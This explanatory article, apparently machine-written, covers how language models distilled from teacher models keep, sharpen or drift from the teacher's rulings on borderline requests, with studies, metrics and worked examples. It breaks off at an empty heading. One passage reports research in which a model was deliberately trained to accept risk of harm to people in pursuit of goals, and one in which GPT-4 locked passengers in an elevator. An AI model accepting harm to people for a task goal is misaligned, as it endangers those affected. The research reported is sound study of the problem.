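# How models trained on other models' outputs inherit judgments on borderline cases

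## What it means to inherit a borderline judgment, and how it is measured

Many language models learn partly from other language models. A developer collects answers or scores from a model that already works well (the teacher) and trains another model (the student) on them. This is usually called knowledge distillation, or just distillation. Developers use it to give a small, cheap model some of the ability of a large one, to combine several specialist models into one, or to get training labels faster than human annotators could write them.

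Along with skill, a teacher model's output contains judgments about which requests are too dangerous to answer, how much risk is acceptable, and whether a joke is cruel. When a rule clearly settles a case, a competent student model will mostly agree with the teacher, no matter which model taught it. In borderline cases, which the rule leaves open, the student might adopt the teacher's judgments, make them more one-sided, or move away from them, and these outcomes are easy to confuse.

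### Three routes from teacher to student

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. In classical distillation, as *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes it, training adjusts the student until its probabilities resemble the teacher's. This requires access to the teacher's full probabilities. Training on written answers requires only the teacher's text. The teacher answers a set of questions, and the student learns to reproduce the answers token by token. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on answers written by a model instead of a person.

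In the remaining route, the student writes and the teacher only scores. In on-policy distillation, the student drafts an answer and the teacher computes the probability of each token in the draft. In a common version, training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one. Scores can also be much coarser. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training on written principles, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and those picks become the training signal (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025, *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*).

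Suppose the teacher would allow a certain request six times in ten. Its probabilities show that 60–40 split directly, but a single written answer shows only a yes or a no, so the split appears only across many answers. If the teacher instead scores the student's own draft, the score rates that draft and, as Song and Zheng point out, gives the student little direct help in moving towards an alternative it almost never tries.

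### What makes a case borderline

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) contains a rule against promoting or facilitating illegal activity. In the accompanying example, a user asks for tips for getting away with shoplifting, and the ideal response is a refusal. But hobbyists, locked-out tenants and burglars all ask how to pick a lock, and the instructions are the same for all of them. The wording of the rule does not settle whether a model that answers is facilitating crime.

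Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, describes borderline cases as doubtful ones that give rise to competing verdicts. For example, a car is clearly a vehicle, but people disagree about whether an elevator is one, and they change their own answers from one occasion to the next.

Language models disagree both with each other and with themselves. In a study by He and colleagues, a panel of models judged whether rules were met in 5,000 scenarios from real user conversations. The panel's verdicts became more consistent when the researchers rewrote the ambiguous rules or told the judges how to interpret them, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from the rules' wording. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models the same 2,939 everyday dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" several times. The models contradicted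 their own earlier verdicts in 4–13% of cases. When the researchers changed how a dilemma was told, the verdicts that flipped were concentrated in the morally ambiguous dilemmas.

The entry on vagueness in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes questions that no inquiry could answer, such as whether cutting one head off a two-headed man decapitates him, from most doubtful cases, which are doubtful only given the means available for answering them. The lock-picking request involves both kinds of doubt. One more question might reveal why the person is asking, but whether general instructions amount to "facilitating" may have no answer. A test that offers only "permitted" and "forbidden" will miss cases where the model's best response is to ask that question.

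### Keep, sharpen, drift

For example, a teacher sampled many times on the lock-picking request rules it "permitted" in 60% of samples. Three students trained on this teacher then receive the same request.

| Student's share of "permitted" | Outcome | Same most frequent answer as the teacher? | Chance that one teacher sample and one student sample agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | keep | yes | 52% |
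| 85% | sharpen | yes | 57% |
| 40% | drift | no | 48% |

A student model keeps a ruling when it gives each answer as often as its teacher does. It sharpens the ruling when it favors the teacher's preferred answer more strongly than the teacher does, and it drifts when it moves towards another answer.

The two right-hand columns show that the obvious measurements work badly here. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, distinguished fidelity, meaning how closely a student matches its teacher's predictions, from how often the student is right. One of their measures of fidelity is top-1 agreement, the share of inputs on which teacher and student have the same most likely answer. On the lock-picking request, the keeping student and the sharpening student both get a perfect score on this measure. Top-1 agreement also exaggerates small differences.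 Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give the example of two models that assign 49% and 51% to the same option and so get opposite verdicts, although their predictions are nearly identical. Models at 99% and 51% get the same verdict despite the large gap between their probabilities.

Comparing one sample from each model is even worse, because sharpening raises the agreement score. If the teacher answers "permitted" 60% of the time, a student that reproduces that rate exactly agrees with it 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while a student that always answers "permitted" agrees 60% of the time.

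Goel and colleagues use the same sum of products in their similarity index, then subtract the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. That correction assumes every question has a right answer, which borderline cases do not have. Stanton and colleagues also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is about 0.18 for the sharpening student and 0.08 for the drifting one, so it detects both changes but not their direction. For a single item, it is best to compare the two percentages directly.

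### Why overall agreement misleads

Most test sets consist largely of clear cases, so a high overall agreement rate can hide disagreement on borderline ones. Suppose a test has 900 clear items and 100 borderline ones, and the student agrees with its teacher on 99% of the clear items and 60% of the borderline ones. They then agree on 951 of the 1,000 items, or 95.1%. This suggests that the student has inherited its teacher's judgments faithfully, even though it disagrees on 40 of the 100 borderline items.

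Even the 60% overstates the teacher's influence. Teacher and student have often read much the same text before any distillation, and they may agree for that reason alone. To measure this, researchers can use a control student, which is the same model trained without the teacher or with a neutral one. If the control already agrees with the teacher on 55% of the borderline items, the teacher accounts for five percentage points. On the full test, those five points amount to half a point.

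Unrelated models can agree surprisingly often. Goel and colleagues note that two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of items by chance. Stanton and colleagues imagine three models trained separately, without distillation, with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The strongest must agree with the middle one on at least 70% of items, but can agree with the weakest on at most 60%.

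*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) reports an image-recognition result close to the worked example. The models read digits in photographs of house numbers. A control network that never saw the teacher's output disagreed with the teacher on 4.5% of test images. The most faithful distilled students disagreed on 4.2%, as did a second control trained with a uniform distribution, which contained no information, in place of the teacher's probabilities. Anyone who looked only at the distilled students would have attributed their nearly 96% agreement with the teacher to the teacher's influence.

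Training on another model's outputs can make a model much more accurate overall but more biased on ambiguous items. In *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation*, Al Hannan, Garcia and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to grade AI tutors, including on whether a tutor had identified the pupil's mistake: "Yes", "To Some Extent" or "No". They first trained it on human labels, then added 12,150 tutor responses that Claude Opus 4.7 had written and labelled. Accuracy on this task rose from 74% to 92%, but the share of "To Some Extent" items that the model graded as "Yes" also rose, from 50% to 65%. These results were measured against human experts' verdicts, so they do not show whether Claude itself leaned towards "Yes".

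### What a decisive test needs

A test that could settle whether a student inherited its teacher's borderline rulings needs four things:

- items that the researchers identified as borderline before they trained the student
- repeated samples from teacher and student on each item
- a control student
- two teachers that rule in opposite ways

Choosing borderline items before comparing teacher and student avoids circularity, because a researcher who picks them from the items where the two models disagree will always find drift. Human disagreement offers an independent way to choose. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) used sentence pairs that each have 100 human judgments on whether one sentence follows from the other, and images that have about 50 judgments each. They argue that where people legitimately disagree, the split is the correct answer and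 the majority vote distorts it. With such data, a researcher can classify an item as borderline because people split 60–40 on it, before any model labels it.

A dilemma that is borderline for people may not be borderline for the teacher model. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured how widely each model's verdicts on a dilemma spread over repeated samples, on a scale from 0 (always the same verdict) to 1 (all five possible verdicts equally often). GPT-4.1 averaged 0.04 and DeepSeek V3 0.16. A teacher like GPT-4.1 gives nearly the same verdict every time on most of these dilemmas, so its student has little variation to inherit. Researchers therefore need to check that the items are borderline for the teacher as well as for people.

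Estimating a model's split on a single item takes many samples. With 15 samples from a teacher whose true split is 60–40, the observed share has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so a student at 40% could easily look like one at 60%. A hundred samples reduce the error to about 5 points, and averaging over many items also helps. The prompt has to stay fixed too. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept the dilemmas the same and changed only how the prompt organised the task, verdicts under the different structured formats matched just 67.6% of the time. A teacher and a student tested in different formats could therefore seem to differ only because of the format.

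Stanton and colleagues trained a second student as a control, using the same procedure but an unrelated teacher. If both students match the original teacher equally well, the match reflects general competence. Mason-Williams and colleagues were stricter, counting transfer only where the student came significantly closer to the teacher than both of their controls.

Fine-tuning on almost anything might make a student bolder or more cautious, and with only one teacher, this side effect can look like inheritance even when the study includes a control. Using two teachers that judge borderline cases in opposite ways removes most of the doubt, since a side effect of fine-tuning itself should push both students in the same direction.

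In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of human harm in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid it. They also trained a neutral copy and kept the untouched model for comparison. In a benchmark of workplace dilemmas, the harm-accepting copy avoided the harmful option in 25% of scenarios and the harm-avoiding copy in 56%, compared with 51% for the untouched model and 49% for the neutral copy. Tang and Yen then trained the students only on answers to ordinary science questions that all four versions had answered correctly.

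This design is among the cleanest in the field, but it still can't distinguish between keeping a borderline judgment and sharpening it, because harm avoidance is measured as a rate over a whole set of scenarios. A rate of 60% could come from a model that splits 60–40 on every scenario, or from one that always avoids harm in six scenarios out of ten and never in the other four.

### Three kinds of borderline case

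Researchers have tested different things under the heading of difficult judgments.

A case is vague when it is unclear where a word stops applying. The lock-picking request is vague if the doubt is about what counts as "facilitating". The case of the tutor who identified a pupil's mistake "to some extent" is also vague. More detail about the situation may not settle such cases. He et al. find the same vagueness in principles written for AI systems, such as an instruction to choose the response that is "less risky for humanity in the long run".

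People can disagree about a question even when its meaning is clear. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took American survey questions and kept those on which the majorities of two groups chose different answers. For political party, this left 200 questions. Their agreement score counts only the model's answers that match either group's majority, and gives the share of those that side with one group. They call it amplification when this score is more lopsided than the training data. For example, if 70% of the training examples give one party's answer and the model's agreement score for that party is 85%, the amplification is 0.15. This is sharpening measured across a set of questions, relative to the training data instead of a teacher.

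When goals conflict, the goals and the facts may all be clear, but nothing fixes how much of one goal to give up for the other. Tang and Yen's workplace dilemmas set an operational objective against a stated risk to people. In an exchange described by He and colleagues, GPT-4 played an elevator controller bound by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and locked two passengers in to protect them from an epidemic outside. When later told that time had passed, it let them out, saying that holding them longer risked doing more harm than good.

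A finding about one kind of case may not apply to another, or even to a related behaviour. Tang and Yen's opposed teachers generally led their students to judge the workplace dilemmas differently, but the same students showed no consistent difference in how often they complied with plainly harmful requests.

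## What copying a teacher's probabilities does to uncertain cases

A student model can learn a teacher's 60–40 split on a borderline case only if the training data preserves it. That depends on how the developer turns the teacher's judgments into labels, and some common methods discard the split before training begins.

### From a split to a label

Suppose the developer has thousands of requests like the lock-picking one, and the teacher permits each of them 60% of the time. A soft label contains the teacher's full probabilities, while a hard label contains a single answer, which the developer can choose in several ways.

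| Label for each request | Share of "permitted" in the training data |
|---|---|
| the teacher's probabilities (soft label) | 60% |
| one random answer | about 60% |
| one answer sampled at temperature 0.5 | 69% |
| the majority of five random answers | 68% |
| the teacher's likeliest answer | 100% |

Temperature controls how random a model's answers are. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At 0.5, each probability is squared, so a 0.6 chance of "permitted" becomes 0.36, the 0.4 chance of the other ruling becomes 0.16, and "permitted" ends up with 0.36 / 0.52, or 69%. This assumes that a single token gives the ruling. In a longer answer, temperature acts on every token, and the effect on the final ruling could be larger or smaller. With majority voting, if each answer has a 60% chance of being "permitted", a majority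 of five answers comes out as "permitted" 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 does so 85% of the time. Low temperatures and majority votes are sensible ways to get better labels for questions that have a right answer, but on a borderline case they make the labels favor the likelier ruling more than the teacher's probabilities do, before training even begins.

Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the labels. If q is the student's probability of "permitted", the usual loss for a soft label of 60% "permitted" is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q). The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), so q = 0.6. If each request is instead labelled with one answer drawn at random from the teacher's probabilities, the average loss over many similar requests has the same form, so the best q is again about 60%.

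Researchers often also use a temperature during training, typically 4, to raise the probabilities of the teacher's less likely answers. This turns a 60–40 split into 53–47. Because they apply the temperature to both models, the student still matches the teacher best by learning the original 60–40. If a developer softened only the teacher's labels, the student would learn 53–47.

The result for single random answers holds only if the student treats similar requests alike. A large student that sees the same few thousand requests many times can memorise each one's label and become nearly certain about all of them. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) trained ten small language models on GPT-2's answers to biomedical questions, with one sampled answer per question. The students' answers varied noticeably less than GPT-2's, which Cui and Pei attribute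 to having only one sample per question.

The other experiments showed no such narrowing. Twenty students that learned from identical teacher outputs varied very slightly more than the teacher. On handwritten digits, students that saw only the teacher's most likely answer ended up about as uncertain as the teacher. But most digits are clear cases, and a small classifier cannot memorise a separate answer for every image, so this result is weak evidence about borderline rulings.

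Using several answers per question may help. When Cui and Pei used five answers instead of one, R², which measured how well the students' variability tracked the teacher's, rose from 0.07 to 0.14. But a model they fine-tuned directly, without distillation, scored 0.15, so the extra answers may only have undone some of the damage distillation caused.

Forward Kullback–Leibler divergence weights mismatches by the teacher's probabilities, and reverse divergence weights them by the student's. Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026) note in *Distilling What Matters* that both have the same optimum, the teacher's distribution. The choice of loss therefore matters less than some accounts suggest. A student that copies the 60–40 split has a divergence of zero in both directions, while one that always answers "permitted" has a reverse divergence of log(1/0.6), or about 0.51. Singh and colleagues are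 therefore wrong to write that reverse divergence is lowest when the student puts everything on one answer, at least for a student that can output any probabilities. Reverse divergence favours one-sided answers only when the student cannot reproduce the teacher's distribution and can match only part of it.

A teacher's stated confidence can also differ from the uncertainty in its answers. It might split 60–40 over repeated samples and still say it is 95% sure. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compares three students that started from the same model and differed only in the confidence figure they learned to state. The first learned estimates from a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The second learned how often the original model's repeated answers agreed, and the third learned the confidence that the original model stated. Each student reproduced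 the pattern of its own labels, even on questions outside the training domain. The student trained on stated confidence was about as far from the probe's estimates as the original model had been (0.59 against 0.58 in one group of questions), so it kept the original model's overconfidence.

### Students that could match their teachers but don't

A student trained on perfect soft labels may still not copy its teacher exactly. Stanton and colleagues (2021) studied this using self-distillation, in which the student has the same architecture as its teacher and therefore the capacity to match it exactly. On handwritten digits, a small network agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80% even when the researchers added synthetic images to the training data.

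The main cause was optimisation, since the students did not match the teacher even on the images they trained on. One student reached 79% agreement on its training data after 300 passes and only 83% after 5,000. It reached nearly 100% when it started closer to the teacher, with initial weights that were a mixture of 37.5% teacher weights and 62.5% random values, but it still failed with 25% teacher weights. Giving it the same random weights the teacher had started from made no difference.

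The student image classifiers learned from scratch, whereas a language-model student normally starts from a pretrained network, sometimes the same one as its teacher. It may therefore start much closer to its teacher than the image classifiers did, so the 80% ceiling may not apply to language models.

Later work disagrees about how much fidelity to the teacher matters. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of training data and compared each distilled student with a control student trained on ordinary labels. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, the control was right 35% of the time and the distilled student about 61%. Distilled students never agreed with the teacher 100% of the time, but accuracy improved more when distillation raised agreement further above the control's level. Replacing the teacher's probabilities with hard labels reduced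 the gain, especially when data was scarce. Students evidently use information in the probabilities that a teacher gives to its second and third choices.

*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) found no such link in language models. The researchers distilled students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 tasks. On six sets of mathematics problems, the correlation between a student's accuracy and its agreement with the teacher ranged from −0.63 to −0.09. Accuracy was also largely unrelated to how closely the student's written reasoning resembled the teacher's.

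These tasks have right answers, so a student can improve by disagreeing with a teacher that is wrong, which isn't possible with a borderline ruling. The finding about reasoning is more relevant to borderline cases. A student that reaches its teacher's conclusions through different reasoning could easily disagree with the teacher on a new case where the considerations are closely balanced, though Ramesh and colleagues did not test such cases.

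### Less sure where the teacher was unsure

*On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) compares teacher and student item by item, because overall agreement can hide what happens on doubtful items. It covers 18 combinations of models and training settings on image data and 12 on text data. The text tasks include judging whether one sentence follows from another and sorting news stories by topic. In some combinations the student has the same architecture as the teacher, and in others it is smaller or of a different type.

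For each item, they took the teacher's most likely answer and recorded the probability u that the teacher and the student each gave it. They converted these probabilities to log-odds, log(u / (1 − u)), which spreads out values near 0% and 100%. On this scale, 50% is 0, 60% is 0.41, 90% is 2.2 and 99% is 4.6. They then plotted the teacher's log-odds on the horizontal axis and the student's on the vertical axis, so a perfect copy would put every point on the diagonal.

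The student's confidence differed systematically from the teacher's. On image tasks, the student was often even less confident than the teacher where the teacher's confidence was low, and on most text tasks it was often even more confident where the teacher's confidence was high. Nagarajan and colleagues call both patterns exaggerated confidence.

To measure this, they fitted a straight line to part of each plot. A slope above 1 means the student's confidence changes faster than the teacher's. For images, they used the quarter of items on which the teacher was least confident. On test data, the slope was above 1 in all 18 settings, ranging from 1.03 to 1.60. For text, they used the most confident quarter, and the slope was above 1 in seven of 12 settings. Two of those seven slopes were only 1.01 and 1.02, and one was 21.5, too steep to plausibly describe the whole group. The researchers treat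 the slope as a rough proxy. The evidence is solid for images but suggests something closer to a tendency for text.

This differs from the sharpening that a low sampling temperature causes. A temperature of 0.5 makes every ruling more one-sided, turning 60% into 69% and 95% into 99.7%. A student that agrees with its teacher at 75% and has a slope of 1.2 on either side would turn the teacher's 95% into 96.5%, but 60% into 57%. It would be slightly more confident than its teacher on clear cases and less confident on doubtful ones. With only two possible answers, a teacher at 52% could easily have a student that prefers the other one. Under the definitions used here, the loss of confidence on uncertain images is drift, because probability moves away from the teacher's preferred answer.

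The pattern seems less consistent on the text tasks, where the students' points for items with low teacher confidence were widely scattered on both sides of the diagonal. Some of these items became more one-sided and others less so, and these changes could cancel out in an average.

The pattern probably doesn't have a simple explanation. It appeared even when student and teacher had the same architecture, so the student was not simply too small, and it persisted with more than twice as much training. In one CIFAR-100 experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between student and teacher tended to be higher on images where the teacher was less confident, so the student tended to match the teacher least closely on the images most like borderline cases.

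The images on which the student lost confidence were roughly those that at least one of the two models had classified wrongly. The student had corrected some of the teacher's mistakes and made new ones, which the researchers conjecture involve "inherently fuzzy" images that resemble several classes. When they repeated the plot using the correct class instead of the class the teacher ranked highest, the loss of confidence became much weaker or vanished. This means the student had mostly reduced the probability of wrong answers. A borderline ruling has no correct class, so nobody can say in advance which way the probability would go.

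### Why weak patterns fade

Nagarajan and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, which they prove for linear regression. Training inputs vary more along some directions than others. If many requests in a dataset differ in whether they mention a weapon, that feature forms a strong direction, while a distinction that separates only a handful of requests forms a weak one. Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns strong directions first.

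Suppose a teacher starts from zero and continuously adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error. Along a direction of strength λ, where the correct value is y, its prediction f changes at the rate λ(y − f). After training for a time T it has reached

f = y(1 − exp(−λT)).

The student then learns from the teacher's predictions, so its target along this direction is y(1 − exp(−λT)) instead of y. After training for a time S it has reached

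y(1 − exp(−λT))(1 − exp(−λS)).

The student's factor is the product of two terms, each below one. When both terms are close to one, the product is only slightly smaller, but when both are small, the product is much smaller than either. For example, let λT be 3 for a strong direction and 0.3 for a weak one.

| | Strong direction learned | Weak direction learned | Weak relative to strong |
|---|---|---|---|
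| Teacher | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Student, trained as long as the teacher | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Student, trained ten times as long | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The student has learned nearly as much of the strong direction as the teacher but only about a quarter as much of the weak one. With much more training it catches up, and in the limit it copies the teacher exactly, so in this linear setting the effect depends on stopping training early.

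The theorem compares a teacher and a student at the points in training where each has learned the same amount of the strong direction, which is slightly different from the comparison in the table. At those points, the student has learned strictly less of any weaker direction. In the example, the student has learned 0.90 of the strong direction and 0.07 of the weak one. When the teacher had reached 0.90 earlier in its training, it had already learned 0.21 of the weak direction, three times as much as the student. The proof assumes a linear model with more parameters than training examples, squared error, infinitely small training steps and weights that start at zero.

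None of these assumptions describes a language model, and the link to confidence comes from experiments rather than the theorem. Nagarajan and colleagues gave 20% of the CIFAR-100 training images a random wrong label. Earlier research had shown that networks fit such labels through weak directions. The teacher had low confidence on these images, as expected, and the student had even lower confidence. The student was also more accurate on test images than its identically built teacher (72.7% against 69.8%), because it had discarded more of the noise. In small nonlinear networks, the student's weights also moved faster along the stronger direction in nearly all the randomly chosen pairs of directions the researchers examined.

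The same mechanism could both help and harm a student's rulings on borderline cases. If the student learns strong patterns first, it could lose the teacher's errors, which helps, as it does with wrong labels on photographs. But it could also lose a careful exception, because the teacher's treatment of an unusual case may rest on a distinction that few training examples reveal, such as that between a locked-out tenant and someone who merely claims to be one.

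The assumption that weights start at zero also matters. If the student starts with some other prediction, the same equation gives a weighted average of that prediction, with weight exp(−λS), and the teacher's, with weight 1 − exp(−λS). With λS = 0.3, the starting prediction keeps 74% of the weight. A pretrained student might therefore stay close to its earlier prediction wherever the teacher's signal is weak, though this extrapolates from a linear equation. The same pull towards the learner's prior becomes important when models train on each other over several generations.

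### Errors that more data cannot remove

Random variation in the teacher's answers averages out as more answers are collected, but a consistent lean in its rulings does not, because it is present in every answer. Cui and Pei prove for linear regression that averaging k answers per item divides the variance due to randomness in the answers by k.

Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, study a regression problem in which the teacher smooths its predictions too heavily, which creates a systematic error. They prove that the error of a student that matches the teacher's predictions stays above a fixed level, regardless of the amount of data or how the researcher tunes the student's own smoothing. The proof constructs a particular family of problems, so it shows that this failure can happen, but not that it happens to every student with a biased teacher. In simulations with small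 neural networks, a student that copied its teacher also levelled off at a higher error than one trained by their alternative method.

In that method, the teacher predicts the student's errors instead of the answers. The researcher compares the student's predictions with true labels, trains the teacher's type of model on the differences, uses that model to correct the student, and repeats the process. In a toy example, a teacher always predicts 80% of the true value, so a student that copies it does too. If the teacher instead predicts the remaining error, it supplies 80% of the missing 20%, which brings the student to 96%. The next round brings it to 99.2%.

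The correction depends on true labels, and borderline cases have none. Suppose a teacher permits a request 60% of the time and a panel of people would permit it 45% of the time. The method could remove the difference only if the developer collected the panel's votes and chose to treat them as true labels. Otherwise, a student that copies the teacher well will also permit the request about 60% of the time, no matter how many of the teacher's answers it sees.

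The theorem is consistent with the drift that Nagarajan and colleagues found, because Yamamoto and Wainwright analyse a student that has fully minimised its loss, whereas the image classifiers had not fully minimised theirs. An actual student can inherit its teacher's leanings on well-covered questions but lose the teacher's judgments on rare ones.

### Training on the split itself

If people's disagreement is the right target for an ambiguous item, a developer can train directly on the share of annotators who chose each answer. Singh and colleagues compared these soft labels with majority-vote labels on sentence pairs, politeness ratings of messages, and a set of images selected to include many ambiguous ones. In each case they trained only a small classifier on top of a frozen pretrained network, and repeated the training with ten random seeds.

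| Dataset | Divergence from the human split, majority labels | Divergence, soft labels | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 0.367 | 0.319 | 13% |
| Politeness ratings | 0.430 | 0.361 | 16% |
| Ambiguous images | 0.596 | 0.406 | 32% |

The paper reports an average reduction of 32%, but its figures support that number only for the images. Soft labels raised accuracy on the sentence pairs from 51.8% to 55.3% and made no significant difference to accuracy on the other two datasets.

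The researchers also tested whether the classifier was uncertain about the same items as people. They measured uncertainty as entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are evenly spread. On the sentence pairs, the correlation between human and model entropy rose from 0.13 with majority labels to 0.28 with soft labels. On the images, it rose from 0.35 to 0.49. Even with soft labels, the model was still confident about many sentence pairs that divide people. This may be partly because the frozen network does not represent what makes those pairs ambiguous.

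This experiment uses a group of people as the teacher, so it measures how well a student can learn a split in judgment, not whether it inherits a model's ruling. It does confirm that reducing divided labels to a single answer loses information the student could have used. Soft labels from a teacher model should also preserve this information, provided that the model's probabilities still contain a split.

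Some recent methods instead weaken the teacher's influence where it is uncertain. Sengupta and colleagues distilled a 7-billion-parameter language model into one of 3 billion. Learning from the teacher improved the student's results by a median of 4% where the teacher was confident and by only 0.5% where it was not. Their method therefore compares the two models' confidence at each token. When the teacher is less confident than the student, training shifts from forward towards reverse divergence, and one version adds a term that pushes the student to be more confident.

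Another part of the method skips a training update when the teacher's uncertainty is unusually high and the student's is not. It measures uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of each model and checking whether the predictions change. This is meant to separate uncertainty that comes from the teacher's limits from uncertainty that comes from an ambiguous question. A teacher that stays at 60–40 throughout the check would not trigger a skipped update. But the token-by-token comparison measures only how evenly the probabilities are spread, so the same 60–40 split could still trigger the push towards greater confidence. The benchmarks cover instruction following, chat, code and mathematics, where a firm answer is usually better than a divided one.

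## Students trained to grade and classify, including students stronger than their teachers

A model that grades or classifies gives each item one of a few labels, so researchers can check whether a student gives the same label as its teacher. Students mostly do well on clear cases, but on borderline ones, some have copied their teacher's mistakes and others have failed to learn the teacher's boundary between labels.

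### A tutor grader that favours "Yes"

After training on Claude Opus 4.7's labels, the tutor grader built by Al Hannan and colleagues graded 97.7% of the clear "Yes" items and 94.5% of the clear "No" items correctly. But the training also made it more likely to grade "To Some Extent" items as "Yes".

The simplest explanation would be that Claude had labelled generously and the student had picked up the habit. The label counts don't support this.

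| Did the tutor identify the mistake? | Human annotators | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1,069 (59%) | 4,387 (36%) |
| To Some Extent | 137 (8%) | 1,133 (9%) |
| No | 592 (33%) | 6,630 (55%) |

Claude gave "Yes" much less often than the human annotators did. Even among the responses it did not mark "No", it chose the middle label about one time in five, compared with one in nine for the humans.

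However, the counts do not fully rule out inheritance, because Claude and the humans labelled different responses. Claude produced three good, three average and three poor tutor responses for each of 1,350 invented conversations, so a third of the set, 4,050 responses, was meant to be average. Claude used "To Some Extent" only 1,133 times, so it must have labelled at least 2,917 of the average responses "Yes" or "No". Those labels may be fair, since a tutor can spot the mistake and still give mediocre guidance, but the student model saw few examples of tutors only partly identifying a mistake.

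The training procedure also changed. The earlier model made three passes over the human-labelled data, while the later one made a single pass over the enlarged set with larger batches. Either change could have affected the middle category. The test set also probably contains few ambiguous items, since the human annotators rarely used that label. Finding out whether the student inherited this lean would require having Claude grade the same ambiguous items several times.

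Al Hannan and colleagues also report a lenient accuracy, which rose from 85% to 96%. This score merges "Yes" with "To Some Extent", so it counts every ambiguous item that the student graded "Yes" as correct, which can hide the problem.

### Forty thousand verdicts and no boundary

In *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared a student with its own teacher. The teacher was a commercial evaluator, based on a language model, that scores school English test questions on more than 100 criteria and passes those that score above 0.85. Chen and colleagues trained the student, Qwen2.5-14B, on about 40,000 of the teacher's verdicts and tested it on another 3,593 from batches it had not seen.

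The teacher passed 93.3% of the test items, so a student that passed everything would agree with the teacher 93.3% of the time. The researchers tried three ways of training the student.

| Student | Agreement with teacher | Teacher's fails that it caught | Its fails that the teacher shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 93.3% | 0% | – |
| Trained on verdicts | 93.4% | 8.3% | 55.6% |
| Same, with failed items repeated four times | 91.0% | 22.1% | 28.0% |
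| Trained on the teacher's full reasoning | 73.9% | 63.1% | 15.2% |

The teacher failed about 240 of the test items. The student trained on verdicts failed only about 20 of those, although its output always had the right format. The student trained on the teacher's reasoning failed about 150 of them, but it also failed about 850 items that the teacher had passed. Overall, the student trained on verdicts exaggerated the teacher's tendency to pass items, while the student trained on reasoning shifted towards failing them.

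Agreement also depended on the format of the question.

| Student | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice | Multiple select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on verdicts | 89.6% | 96.8% | 93.2% |
| Same, with failed items repeated | 86.2% | 95.8% | 90.0% |
| Trained on reasoning | 58.6% | 89.0% | 70.8% |
| Teacher against itself on repeat runs | 93.4% | 93.8% | 97.4% |

The last row shows how often the evaluator gave the same verdict when it scored an item again. On multiple-choice questions, the student trained on verdicts agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher agreed with itself. This happens for the same reason that a student that always answers "permitted" agrees with a 60–40 teacher more often than a faithful copy does. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different items, and the rescored items were not a random sample.

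Fill-in-the-blank questions are the closest to borderline cases here, because the question's author must list every acceptable answer and reasonable people can disagree about whether a near-synonym belongs on the list. Competent judges evidently disagree about which questions are acceptable. Chen and colleagues gave 100 questions of each format to three other models, which accepted between 96% and 100% of the multiple-choice questions, but 67%, 87% and 99% of the fill-in-the-blank ones. The team also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa for agreement with the evaluator was about 0.13 at the normal failure rate, and it was no higher for two of the three pairs of other judges.

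The student trained on reasoning had the most trouble with these questions, partly because its training instructions told it to look for flaws. Noisy labels do not explain the difficulty, because the evaluator reversed itself about as often on multiple-choice questions (6.2%) as on fill-in-the-blank ones (6.6%). Chen and colleagues argue that a student easily learns to write like a judge without learning where the judge draws the line. Their results fit that description, but they tested only one student and had no control, and a larger model might do better.

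A student can have nearly the same error rate as its teacher and still make different errors. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used Llama Guard 3, a safety filter with 8 billion parameters, to label about 97,000 prompts for training a set of much smaller filters. On 600 harmless prompts, many of which resembled a violation, the teacher wrongly flagged 4.8% and the smallest generative student 3.8%. The difference, about six prompts, is small enough to be chance, but the two filters might still have flagged mostly different prompts.

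### Inherited mistakes in particle physics

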